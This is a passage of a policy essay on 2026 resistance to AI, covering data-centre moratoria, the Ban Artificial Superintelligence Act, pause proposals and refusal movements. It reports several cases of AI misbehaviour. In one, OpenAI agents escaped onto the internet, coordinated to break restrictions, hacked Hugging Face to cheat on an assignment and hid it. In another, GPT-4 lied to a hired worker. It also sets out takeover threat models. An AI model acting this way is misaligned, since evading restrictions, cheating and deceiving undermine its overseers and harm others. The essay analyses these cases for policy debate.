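Heatmap, a climate news company, compiled its figures from press reports, public records and project announcements (*Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026*, 2026). Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check its totals. Relae is a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

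Withdrawals are the hardest to attribute to local opposition. The largest cancellation in Heatmap's count for early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a $13.5 billion proposal near Port St. Lucie, Florida. It lost a planning vote in October 2025, but its developers did not withdraw it until February, after Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed AI regulation. Local opposition clearly contributed, but it may not have been the only cause. The dollar figures are for planned investment, not developers' losses.

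The counts did not rise steadily through 2026. Relae counted 16, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, but Data Center Watch's total fell between the first and second quarters. Data Center Watch's list of opposition groups more than doubled to 833 early in the year, then grew by only ten.

### Whether blocking a site reduces AI

A town that rejects a data centre reduces the total amount of AI only if the developer can't build elsewhere or loses a lot of time trying. Some evidence suggests that projects move. After a developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project in Stokes County, about 100 miles away, according to Understanding AI. One reader disputed the connection because the Stokes site covers 1,800 acres and the Matthews site only 120. Companies can also build abroad. OpenAI, for example, has announced a gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

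Cancellations still affect only a small share of planned data centres. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) reported that residents or activists were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres in January 2026, and that about 40 per cent of projects that face sustained opposition are cancelled. If that rate held for all 99, developers would lose about 40 projects, or 5 per cent of the total. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compared the 4.7 gigawatts that the projects cancelled in 2025 would have needed with a forecast American demand of 106 gigawatts by 2035. Construction Dive (2026) reported that the number of planned projects in one database tripled between March and August 2026, although some of that growth may come from better tracking.

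Delaying data centres can reduce how much computing power AI companies have in a given year, especially when suitable sites are scarce. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a forecast that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, but the causes included shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. On this evidence, residents have probably slowed some projects and pushed others elsewhere without stopping the growth of AI.

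Many local campaigners would not call this a failure, because they set out to protect one place. Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, voted on a permanent ban in June 2026. Afterwards, a campaigner named Wong told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that "our region is worth protecting" and hoped the vote would encourage others. Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, reported that the organisers wanted other cities to copy the measure. Three nearby cities had adopted moratoria, and Alhambra had banned data centres in its zoning code.

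Some governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). If enough places do the same, developers will have fewer sites to move to and may have to offer better terms. The risk is that the remaining sites will be in poorer towns that need the tax revenue or lack the volunteers for a long campaign.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

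The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would halt new construction and upgrades nationwide, including at sites where work had already begun, so developers could not avoid it by moving to another town or state. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any data centre that develops or runs AI at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, even if they do other work. New York's threshold is 50 megawatts.

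To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws that meet three sets of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future.
- Workers share in the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and affected communities can reject them.

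The laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so it would not lapse once Congress had met the conditions. But a later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of them. The conditions are therefore mainly a bargaining position, with data-centre construction as the leverage. They are very demanding, since no country has found a way to prevent a major technology from displacing workers.

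To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use in countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so most foreign AI data centres would lose access to new American hardware. They could keep the equipment they already had and buy from other suppliers. Existing American data centres would keep running, and developers could still train models in them, so the bill would restrict the growth of computing power without halting model development.

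The bill has little chance of passing while Republicans control Congress and the White House. Understanding AI reported that one superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, put its chances at "less than zero". But the idea has gained supporters. Planetizen reported that in November 2026 several leading and incoming House Democrats urged a national moratorium, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee.

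## Pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence

Campaigners who fear that people will lose control of AI want governments to stop companies from training more capable models, whether or not those companies build more data centres. Most of them would still allow translation software, medical tools and existing chatbots.

### The argument for stopping every developer

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

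1. Developers cannot reliably control AI systems that are more capable than people.
2. Competition prevents any one developer from stopping alone.
3. The loss could be irreversible, because such a system might kill everyone or permanently take power away from people.
4. Governments must therefore stop all developers.

People disagree most about control. Supporters of a halt often cite an incident from July 2026, when more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios reported that the agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers for an assignment, and had tried to hide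 their cheating. Supporters argue that a company that loses track of these agents is unlikely to be able to contain a system better than its own staff at finding security holes.

Critics can reply that OpenAI's security was poor and that better monitoring might have caught the agents within minutes. The agents were also trying to finish an assignment, not to seize power. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer had less control than it thought, though it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

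Stop AI, the Californian protest group, goes further and argues that nobody should build a smarter-than-human system, because no experiment could ever show that it will stay safe forever. No experiment can show that a bridge will stand forever either, but engineers still build bridges when the evidence is good enough. Stop AI's best answer is that a collapsing bridge doesn't end humanity. Its case for a permanent ban therefore depends heavily on how bad and how likely the worst outcome is.

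Estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction vary enormously. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list three main dangers: a superintelligence with goals its developers didn't intend, instability between countries, and deliberate misuse. Sceptics expect smaller disasters to come first and give people time to react, since any AI would depend for years on power stations and chip factories that people run. Supporters of a pause or ban answer that a capable system would have reason to behave well until it no longer needed those people.

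A halt could be worthwhile even if catastrophe is unlikely. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than in most wars. But nobody has a reliable way to arrive at the 1 per cent. Someone could invent a similar figure for almost any new technology, so this argument depends on evidence that AI is unusually dangerous.

The premise about competition is the least disputed, partly because the companies' behaviour supports it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay its models if they outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025, according to Sanders's office. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026. Companies sometimes delay a product on their own, as OpenAI did when it spent about six months testing GPT-4. But delaying a release harms a company much less than ending its training runs while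 its rivals continue.

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because licensing or strict safety standards might reduce the danger enough, or because a halt might be impossible to enforce, especially in China. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

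### Four versions of a halt

PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, Stop AI and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want to stop different kinds of AI development.

| Text | What it would stop | Existing models | How long | What would lift the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal | Training of the most powerful general-purpose systems | No general demand to withdraw them | No fixed date | Guarantees of safety, under an international agency |
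| Future of Life Institute's statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not mentioned | No fixed date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Stop AI's proposal | General-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above | Destroyed | Permanently | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time the development of advanced AI | Destroyed if they count as superintelligence | Permanently for superintelligence, temporarily for advanced AI | For the pause, a working regulator with rules; for the ban, only a new law |

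PauseAI's demand would affect companies immediately because it covers the next models they plan to train. The Future of Life Institute's statement would affect them only once they are developing superintelligence, and they could easily disagree about when that is. An executive could therefore support the statement in good faith and still start a larger training run.

PauseAI models its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would permit training only if developers could guarantee safety. A literal guarantee would be nearly as impossible to give as the proof that Stop AI asks for, so the pause would never end. PauseAI calls the pause temporary, so it presumably has a lower standard in mind, such as the safety standard for aircraft.

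Stop AI would begin by destroying every neural network that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, which is roughly what GPT-4 took. It would then cut the limit ten-trillionfold, to 10¹², because it expects developers to need less computation over time to get the same ability. The group compares the lower limit to IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraflops. But teraflops measure operations per second, while the limit is a total of 10¹² operations, which a modern phone can perform in about a second.

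The lower limit would therefore cover almost every neural network in practical use, including those that analyze medical scans. Stop AI would phase these systems out to avoid infrastructure collapse, though it considers a collapse better than extinction. It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, video and audio. The group answers "Not necessarily" when asked whether it wants to ban all AI, but its proposal comes close to abolition.

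Stop AI also wants a federal agency whose members must believe that smarter-than-human AI is impossible to control. This would protect the ban from industry-friendly officials. It would also exclude any expert who came to think the problem had been solved, so the agency could hardly correct a mistake.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The sponsors announced the Act on 3 September 2026 with a short summary and published the full bill on 23 September. The summary by Sanders and Casar gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one of them:

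- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition would cover a very capable system even if it were harmless, while the second would cover a dangerous one even if it were poor at most human work, such as a system that excelled only at hacking and designing viruses. The second definition is hard to test for because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. Regulators would have to test separate abilities and judge whether together they were enough for a takeover.

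The definitions changed during September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the first definition in the published bill requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is a much higher bar than matching people across a broad range. The second definition now mentions destroying humanity as well as disempowering it.

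The bill would also pause development of advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As Stan explains, the pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

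These conditions make the length of the pause depend heavily on politics. The Senate has to confirm a cabinet secretary, so senators who wanted a longer pause could delay the appointment. A president who opposed the pause could hurry the appointments and issue weak rules. The sponsors describe the pause as temporary, but it could last six months or ten years.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors say is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". A large developer could treat almost any fine as a business expense, but not its own dissolution or a prison term for its chief executive. The penalties could also frighten people whose work is far from superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize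 today’s AI* (2026), they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who knew that a model might be illegal and trained it anyway could be guilty without intending to break the law.

The sponsors want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent its development. Sanders compared this approach to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Cappelletti. Congress can direct the new department to work with the State Department on a treaty, but it can't force other countries to sign. The American pause would begin without waiting for an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to this.

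Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would begin with an international agreement instead. That would address the industry's objection to stopping alone, but any halt would have to wait for negotiations. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a separate bill to prohibit superintelligence, though bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

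### The bill's progress in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) has not become law. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The week the bill appeared, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. Sanders was still seeking support after the November midterms and called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

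In November, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" that he thought might attract Republicans. It would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs something better still. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so Casar would need to write a definition. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code for their research. Banning all such help would be extremely disruptive, but if the ban applied only when no human took part, companies could easily avoid it by having someone approve each step.

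Other members of Congress prefer much weaker measures. On 3 September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that companies could choose whether to follow them.

### Whether the Act would cover Astra

OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the Act. Suppose that in December 2026 a regulator has to decide whether the latest version of Astra is superintelligence under the sponsors' first summary. Astra and its closest rivals can write large programs, translate, draft contracts, answer difficult science questions and solve research problems in mathematics.

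On one reading, the Act covers Astra. The regulator tests Astra against ordinary office workers on 200 written tasks and finds that it does at least as well on most of them. Under the summary's phrase "match or exceed", Astra doesn't need to be better than people. It only has to match them across a "broad range", so its failures on the remaining tasks don't matter. The phrase "domains or tasks" lets the regulator count tasks one by one, without asking whether Astra could do a whole job. Abilities that someone could easily add, for example by connecting Astra to other software, also count. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. On this reading, nobody could develop or deploy Astra, and the new department would supervise its destruction.

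OpenAI's lawyers argue that the Act does not cover Astra, because "human cognitive performance and capabilities" means more than good results on 200 separate tasks. A person can also learn a job over several years, remember what went wrong last winter and run a school. The lawyers want the regulator to compare Astra with an expert in each field, because the summary doesn't specify which humans it means. They cite Sanders's description of superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which is a far higher standard than matching an office worker.

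The lawyers' best argument is probably the structure of the Act, which sets up a pause for advanced AI, followed by federal approval. If the strongest models on sale already counted as superintelligence, the permanent ban would cover them and the department could never approve anything as capable. The sponsors presumably didn't intend to create a licence that no leading model could get. American courts also often resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

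The wording of the first summary supports the regulator's case, but the rest of the Act and the sponsors' stated aims support OpenAI's. The published bill strengthens OpenAI's case because Astra would have to outperform people in most domains or tasks. Astra might still do so if the regulator counted only written tasks and compared it with an average adult. Congress could remove much of this doubt by specifying which tasks count and which humans to compare AI with.

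Another Senate bill, S. 2938, suggests a narrower definition. According to Congress Docket, it defines superintelligence partly by the ability to operate autonomously over long periods. A regulator could then test whether Astra can pursue a goal for months without help, which is easier than testing whether it matches "human" performance.

### The second route to a ban

The September bill might ban Astra even if Astra isn't superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

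The sponsors have said that today's models can hack computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that their bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing systems. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

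A defender of the bill could say that helping with research is different from automating it, and that people still choose the projects and judge the results. The precursor about deception is harder to defend. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a visual impairment to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. If one successful lie is enough, the bill would cover most chatbots released since then, including some far from superintelligence.

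That would be hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The simplest remedy would be to cover only systems that show a trait at a dangerous level, such as being able to deceive trained inspectors repeatedly. Some supporters might prefer to keep the broad wording because companies would then avoid building anything close to a banned system, but a person who faces 20 years in prison should be able to tell what the law bans.

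### Distraction, safety research and stored-up chips

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does and makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. A ban on superintelligence would not help someone denied an insurance payment by a faulty system. But Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms.

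The experiments don't measure how legislators divide their time, which is more limited than public concern. Sanders, at least, has worked on both. In June 2026 he proposed a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Cappelletti reported that several AI company employees had endorsed the Act, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Act could dissolve their employers, so the demand for a ban is not only a form of advertising.

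A more difficult objection is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make powerful models safe. The chatbots of 2023 could not have organised themselves as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 had lasted until now, researchers could have studied such behaviour only in theory or in much weaker systems.

Supporters of a pause can answer that researchers still have plenty to study in existing models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", according to Common Dreams. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A pause would give researchers that time, though they might eventually learn all they could from existing models and need a stronger one.

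The objection is weakest against PauseAI, which would let researchers keep the models they have, and much stronger against Stop AI, which would destroy those models. The Act falls between the two. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so they can test ways of detecting deception, and the Act's ban on possessing a system with a precursor trait could make this a crime. Congress could exempt supervised research, but companies might then relabel ordinary development as safety work.

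Another worry is that AI would advance suddenly when a pause ended. If factories kept making AI chips while nobody could train larger models, companies would have far more computing power by the end of the pause and might make several years' progress at once. A regulator could reduce this risk by raising the training limit gradually. Sanders's separate data-centre bill would also limit the growth of computing power in the United States, so the two bills would work better together than the Act would alone.

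### Company leaders who would slow down together

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come closest to endorsing a pause. In an interview in Davos in January 2026, he said he thought he would support one if every other company and country joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there that he would also prefer more time, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He was confident that he and Hassabis could agree on a pace if American chips stopped going to those rivals.

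Other leaders have said less about what they would accept. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but launched an AI company, xAI, the same year. Altman has said he wants more time, but that does not commit him to stopping. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as Giella reported. That suggests he supports some constraints, but they could be anything from a safety test to a ban.

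By September, Roll Call was reporting calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI development. On the day Sanders and Casar published their bill, technology executives urged the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for more government oversight than Trump wanted. None of this amounts to support for the bill, and a leader can want safety rules without wanting to limit how fast models improve.

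A chief executive who offers to stop training advanced AI if everyone else does risks little as long as that looks impossible. The company can keep training and blame competitors for the lack of an agreement. But the offer may be sincere, because a company that stopped alone would probably lose its investors and best researchers without slowing its rivals much. Competitors who agreed privately to limit their products might also break antitrust law, which gives them a good reason to want the government involved.

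The companies' response when a government proposes binding limits is a better test of their sincerity. They could publish the terms on which they would stop, let inspectors into their data centres or lobby for a treaty. Casar wants Congress to act without waiting for them, and has argued that no other industry is allowed to set safety limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

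## Refusing AI and calling for its abolition

Anyone can refuse to use AI without waiting for a majority in Congress, which a ban on superintelligence would need. Artists, teachers, programmers and at least one comic-book publisher have refused. Abolitionists go further and want to end AI for everyone, including the people who like it. The two groups share many complaints, but people who refuse AI in their own work don't necessarily oppose it elsewhere. A teacher who won't let a chatbot mark essays, for example, may not mind a hospital using software to read scans.

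### Why people refuse

According to Axios' *The AI resisters* (2025), some people avoid AI because of its carbon footprint, while others distrust its output, take pride in human work or fear becoming reliant on it. The reason college students in the class of 2026 gave most often was that they thought it important to do the work themselves. That reason applies only to a student's own use, whereas an objection to carbon emissions or copied art applies to everyone's.

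Scientists who write code and reject generative AI on ethical grounds tend to cite environmental harm and the conduct of AI companies. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), these came up 25 and 24 times respectively among the ethical reasons for not adopting it, while only two answers mentioned a general loss of programming skill. These counts don't measure how many scientists refuse to use generative AI.

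People can also refuse AI without hating it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) is based on interviews with queer artists in spring 2024, which researchers conducted after noticing that respondents to their recruitment surveys were unusually negative about generative AI. The artists' feelings about the technology varied more than how often they used it, which suggests that some avoided it despite fairly mild views. The researchers did not claim the group was representative.

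People don't need legal protection to refuse AI until an employer requires them to use it. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes two American workers who obtained exemptions in 2026 because of their beliefs. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, cited her beliefs as a Unitarian Universalist. David Durman, who helps researchers at the University of Kentucky apply for grants, argued that as a Humanist he had to take personal responsibility for the morality of his actions. He also objected to lost jobs, environmental damage and the theft of creative work.

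American employers must accommodate sincere religious beliefs, and some comparable non-religious ones, unless doing so would be a substantial burden. Both employers agreed to the requests, so no court ruled on them and neither case sets a precedent. Nugent objects that Durman could read what an AI system produced and still apply his own judgment. That answers Durman's point about responsibility but not his other objections, since checking a chatbot's answer doesn't reduce the electricity used to produce it.

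### Professional rules and boycotts

Teachers have organised some of the clearest refusals. In *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), 1,467 signatories pledged not to use generative AI to mark work or design courses, and not to train students to use it in place of their own effort. They also asked schools and colleges to respect their right to refuse. Part of their objection is conditional. They criticise the technology "in its current form" and decline to promote products built on models they consider unethically developed. A model trained on licensed work might meet the objection about development, but the pledge not to use generative AI for marking makes no exception for such models.

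The Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American organisation for writing teachers, took a milder position in March 2026. It affirmed that both students and instructors may decline to use generative AI, AcademicJobs reported. This right protects teachers who refuse without stopping their colleagues from using AI. A group called NYers for an AI Moratorium goes further and wants a complete halt to AI in classrooms.

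In an open letter, 419 researchers from 38 countries called generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", a method in which people interpret interviews or other material and examine how their own experience shapes the interpretation. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, replies that researchers who use the tools carefully are finding that AI can help to make meaning. The signatories have a reasonable point about the core of the method, because a researcher can't delegate self-examination, but it is less clear why this should rule out using AI for routine jobs such as sorting transcripts. Bond University's *Meet the academics refusing to use generative AI* (2026) reports that Tanisha Jowsey, who supports the letter's position, appeared in a Nature feature on academics who refuse to use AI and, according to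 its subtitle, are sick of arguing about it.

A company's refusal lasts only as long as its managers want it to. Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, promised in 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or artwork, "Not now. Not ever", but added that this held as long as he and Anne DePies were in charge. Compliance with a ban on AI is also hard to check. Gentoo, a volunteer project that maintains a version of the Linux operating system, has forbidden AI-written contributions since 2024, but the ban depends largely on contributors being honest.

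In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of chatbots, called for a boycott of generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He doubts that AI will wipe out humanity but fears AI-designed pathogens, escalating wars and attacks on infrastructure. He would end the boycott once companies could make their models trustworthy, and he opposes a permanent ban. He also exempts search engines, recommendations and route-finding as older, predictable kinds of AI. This distinction is not clear-cut, because many search and recommendation services now use neural networks too.

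There is little evidence that boycotts work against AI. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* cites as encouraging OpenAI's closure of its video business, Sora, and Harvard's decision to cancel a ChatGPT contract after undergraduates used it less than expected. But people can find a product useless without objecting to AI, and the same article reports that 84 per cent of American high-school students were using generative AI for schoolwork by May 2025. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, an appeal to "AI haters", the programmer Cecile (2026) calls the wish to boycott AI laudable but argues that nobody can boycott it out of existence.

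### The comparison with abstinence

In January 2026 Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu, professors at the Santa Fe Institute, compared refusing AI to abstinence-only sex education. They argued in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* that only telling teenagers to avoid sex does not reduce pregnancies or infections, and that the same approach to AI will leave people easier to manipulate. They also compared "Zero AI" with ZeroCovid, the attempt to eliminate the coronavirus through strict lockdowns, which provoked a backlash in China. They worry most about people with little power. Privileged students already use AI for college essays and languages, so a campaign for abstinence could deny others the same help.

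The comparison with sex education works where refusal keeps people ignorant. The educators' letter includes a pledge not to put generative AI into the curriculum for the sake of "AI literacy", and students who use chatbots at home anyway may need that teaching. But a teacher can explain how a chatbot works, and why it invents facts, without asking the class to use one. ZeroCovid is a poorer comparison because the Chinese government confined people to their homes, which a teacher who refuses to use AI does not do. It fits abolition better, since abolition would bind people who want to use AI.

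Whether refusal harms students also depends on how much AI helps them. Leon Furze's *The Right to Resist* (2025) defended the educators by arguing that there was no direct evidence that generative AI improves learning. That claim was too strong, because in a Harvard trial published in 2025, physics students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class. But in an experiment at a Turkish high school, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse than others once they lost access to it. Teachers therefore have good grounds for refusing some classroom tools, but not for assuming that all of them fail.

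Moore and Ogbunu mostly judge refusal by its effects on the people who abstain, but some people refuse because they don't want to help with something wrong. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) compares them with architects. In 2020, after a 17-year campaign, the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing execution chambers or spaces for prolonged solitary confinement. The usual objection was that less scrupulous architects would do the work instead, and do it worse. Raphael Sperry, who launched the campaign, and his colleagues argued that the quality of a prison's design is secondary when the people inside are unjustly imprisoned.

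Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was part of a team that wanted to improve the algorithms that advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that a fairer algorithm would still help to run an unjust system, and she refused the project. The team instead used the same kind of statistics to assess judges rather than defendants, building a tool that estimated the risk of a judge unlawfully depriving someone of liberty.

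Workers who refuse AI projects have more effect when they are hard to replace. If an illustrator turns down an AI job, someone else will probably take it, but a company may struggle to replace hundreds of engineers at once. Waging Nonviolence credits one campaign by tech workers, No Azure for Apartheid, with forcing Microsoft to void a contract with the Israeli military.

### McQuillan and decomputing

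Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, has developed one of the most detailed cases against AI as a whole. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), adapted from his book *Resisting AI*, describes AI's core operation as turning messy situations into boundaries that divide people into two groups. Government offices also sort people into categories, and he calls AI "exactly like bureaucracy" because both claim to be neutral while ignoring the details of people's lives.

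He then connects bureaucracy to authoritarian rule. When public services are short of money, officials use this sorting to decide who gets help. Someone whose score crosses a threshold may lose a benefit or service without learning why, and may have nobody to appeal to. McQuillan compares this to a state of exception, in which a government suspends the law during an emergency. The score has the force of law for the person it affects, although no legislature approved it and no court heard the case.

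McQuillan gives the example of NarxCare, a database that scores American patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Vets often prescribe such drugs for dogs in the owner's name, and the system counted some of these prescriptions against the owners. Hospitals and doctors have denied painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. A right to see and challenge the score would help these patients, and unions ask for similar rights at work. McQuillan thinks such remedies are too timid because they would let the scoring continue.

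McQuillan also argues that AI needs enormous amounts of data, electricity and cheap labour, so it keeps expanding in ways that harm other people. His *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* denies that welfare algorithms and job-cutting chatbots are "nasty applications of an otherwise productive technology".

McQuillan's alternative is "decomputing", which involves refusing to depend on large-scale infrastructure, making decisions together in person rather than automating them, and treating resources as shared rather than as data to own. His *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* combines decomputing with degrowth, the view that rich societies should stop pursuing economic growth and put social and environmental needs first. His *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) adds "deautomatisation". He does not want to end all computing, and has argued for "computing within limits" (HOLO, *Dan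 McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI*, 2024).

Workers' and people's councils would make the decisions. A union branch or parent-teacher association could form one and ask how a proposed technology would affect relations between people and the natural world. McQuillan's models include the workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, who planned in the 1970s to make kidney dialysis machines and wind turbines instead. Workers at the GKN factory in Florence occupied the plant when its owner wanted to close it, and raised money to make cargo bikes and solar panels.

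Nathan Schneider's review of *Resisting AI* is sympathetic but finds this alternative thin. Such assemblies have achieved little against large companies and authoritarian states, and Schneider saw no notable ones form after ChatGPT appeared. The closest thing to a major victory over corporate AI was the 2023 writers' strike, which an ordinary trade union won. Data-centre campaigns have since provided better evidence for McQuillan's view, because residents have stopped projects at public meetings and in local votes. But most of those residents were defending one place, and few have gone on to govern technology as he hopes.

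### Abolition on the model of prisons

Prison abolitionists argue that reforms can make prisons look more acceptable while leaving people inside them. They want to shrink the system and deal with harm in other ways. Tacheva, Appedu and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *AI Abolition as Decolonial Rupture in AI Empire*. They use "AI empire" to mean AI as a way of governing people that continues the hierarchies of colonialism, racism and patriarchy. Their argument covers everyday systems such as hiring algorithms, loan decisions, healthcare risk scores and social media moderation, as well as obvious targets such as predictive policing.

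Tacheva and colleagues argue that better regulation, transparency and bias reduction are inadequate because they leave the power to classify people in place. For example, *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, recounts how video software kept removing a professor's head from the screen because it didn't recognise a face that wasn't white. Better facial recognition would make video calls fairer, but it could also help the police track people of colour.

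Healthcare risk scores are a harder case for abolitionists. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, and because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those given extra care from about 18 to 47 per cent. An abolitionist can say that hospitals should help everyone who needs it, but until they can, someone has to decide who goes first, and removing the score might return patients to a system that neglected them before.

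Tacheva and colleagues write that abolition "is not about rejecting technology altogether". They would replace AI empire with technology that communities control. Their examples include Indigenous data projects, Brazilian platform cooperatives and an automated space greenhouse built in socialist Bulgaria. They also cite Cybersyn, a computer network that Salvador Allende's government used to try to coordinate Chilean factories in the early 1970s.

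Cybersyn is an awkward example for abolitionists because its software used statistics to forecast each factory's performance and warn managers of possible problems, much as many companies now use AI. If Cybersyn counts as liberating, the objection is mainly to who runs such systems and for what purpose. That is a stronger argument for changing who controls AI than for abolishing it.

### The Pope, Weinberg and the nuclear comparison

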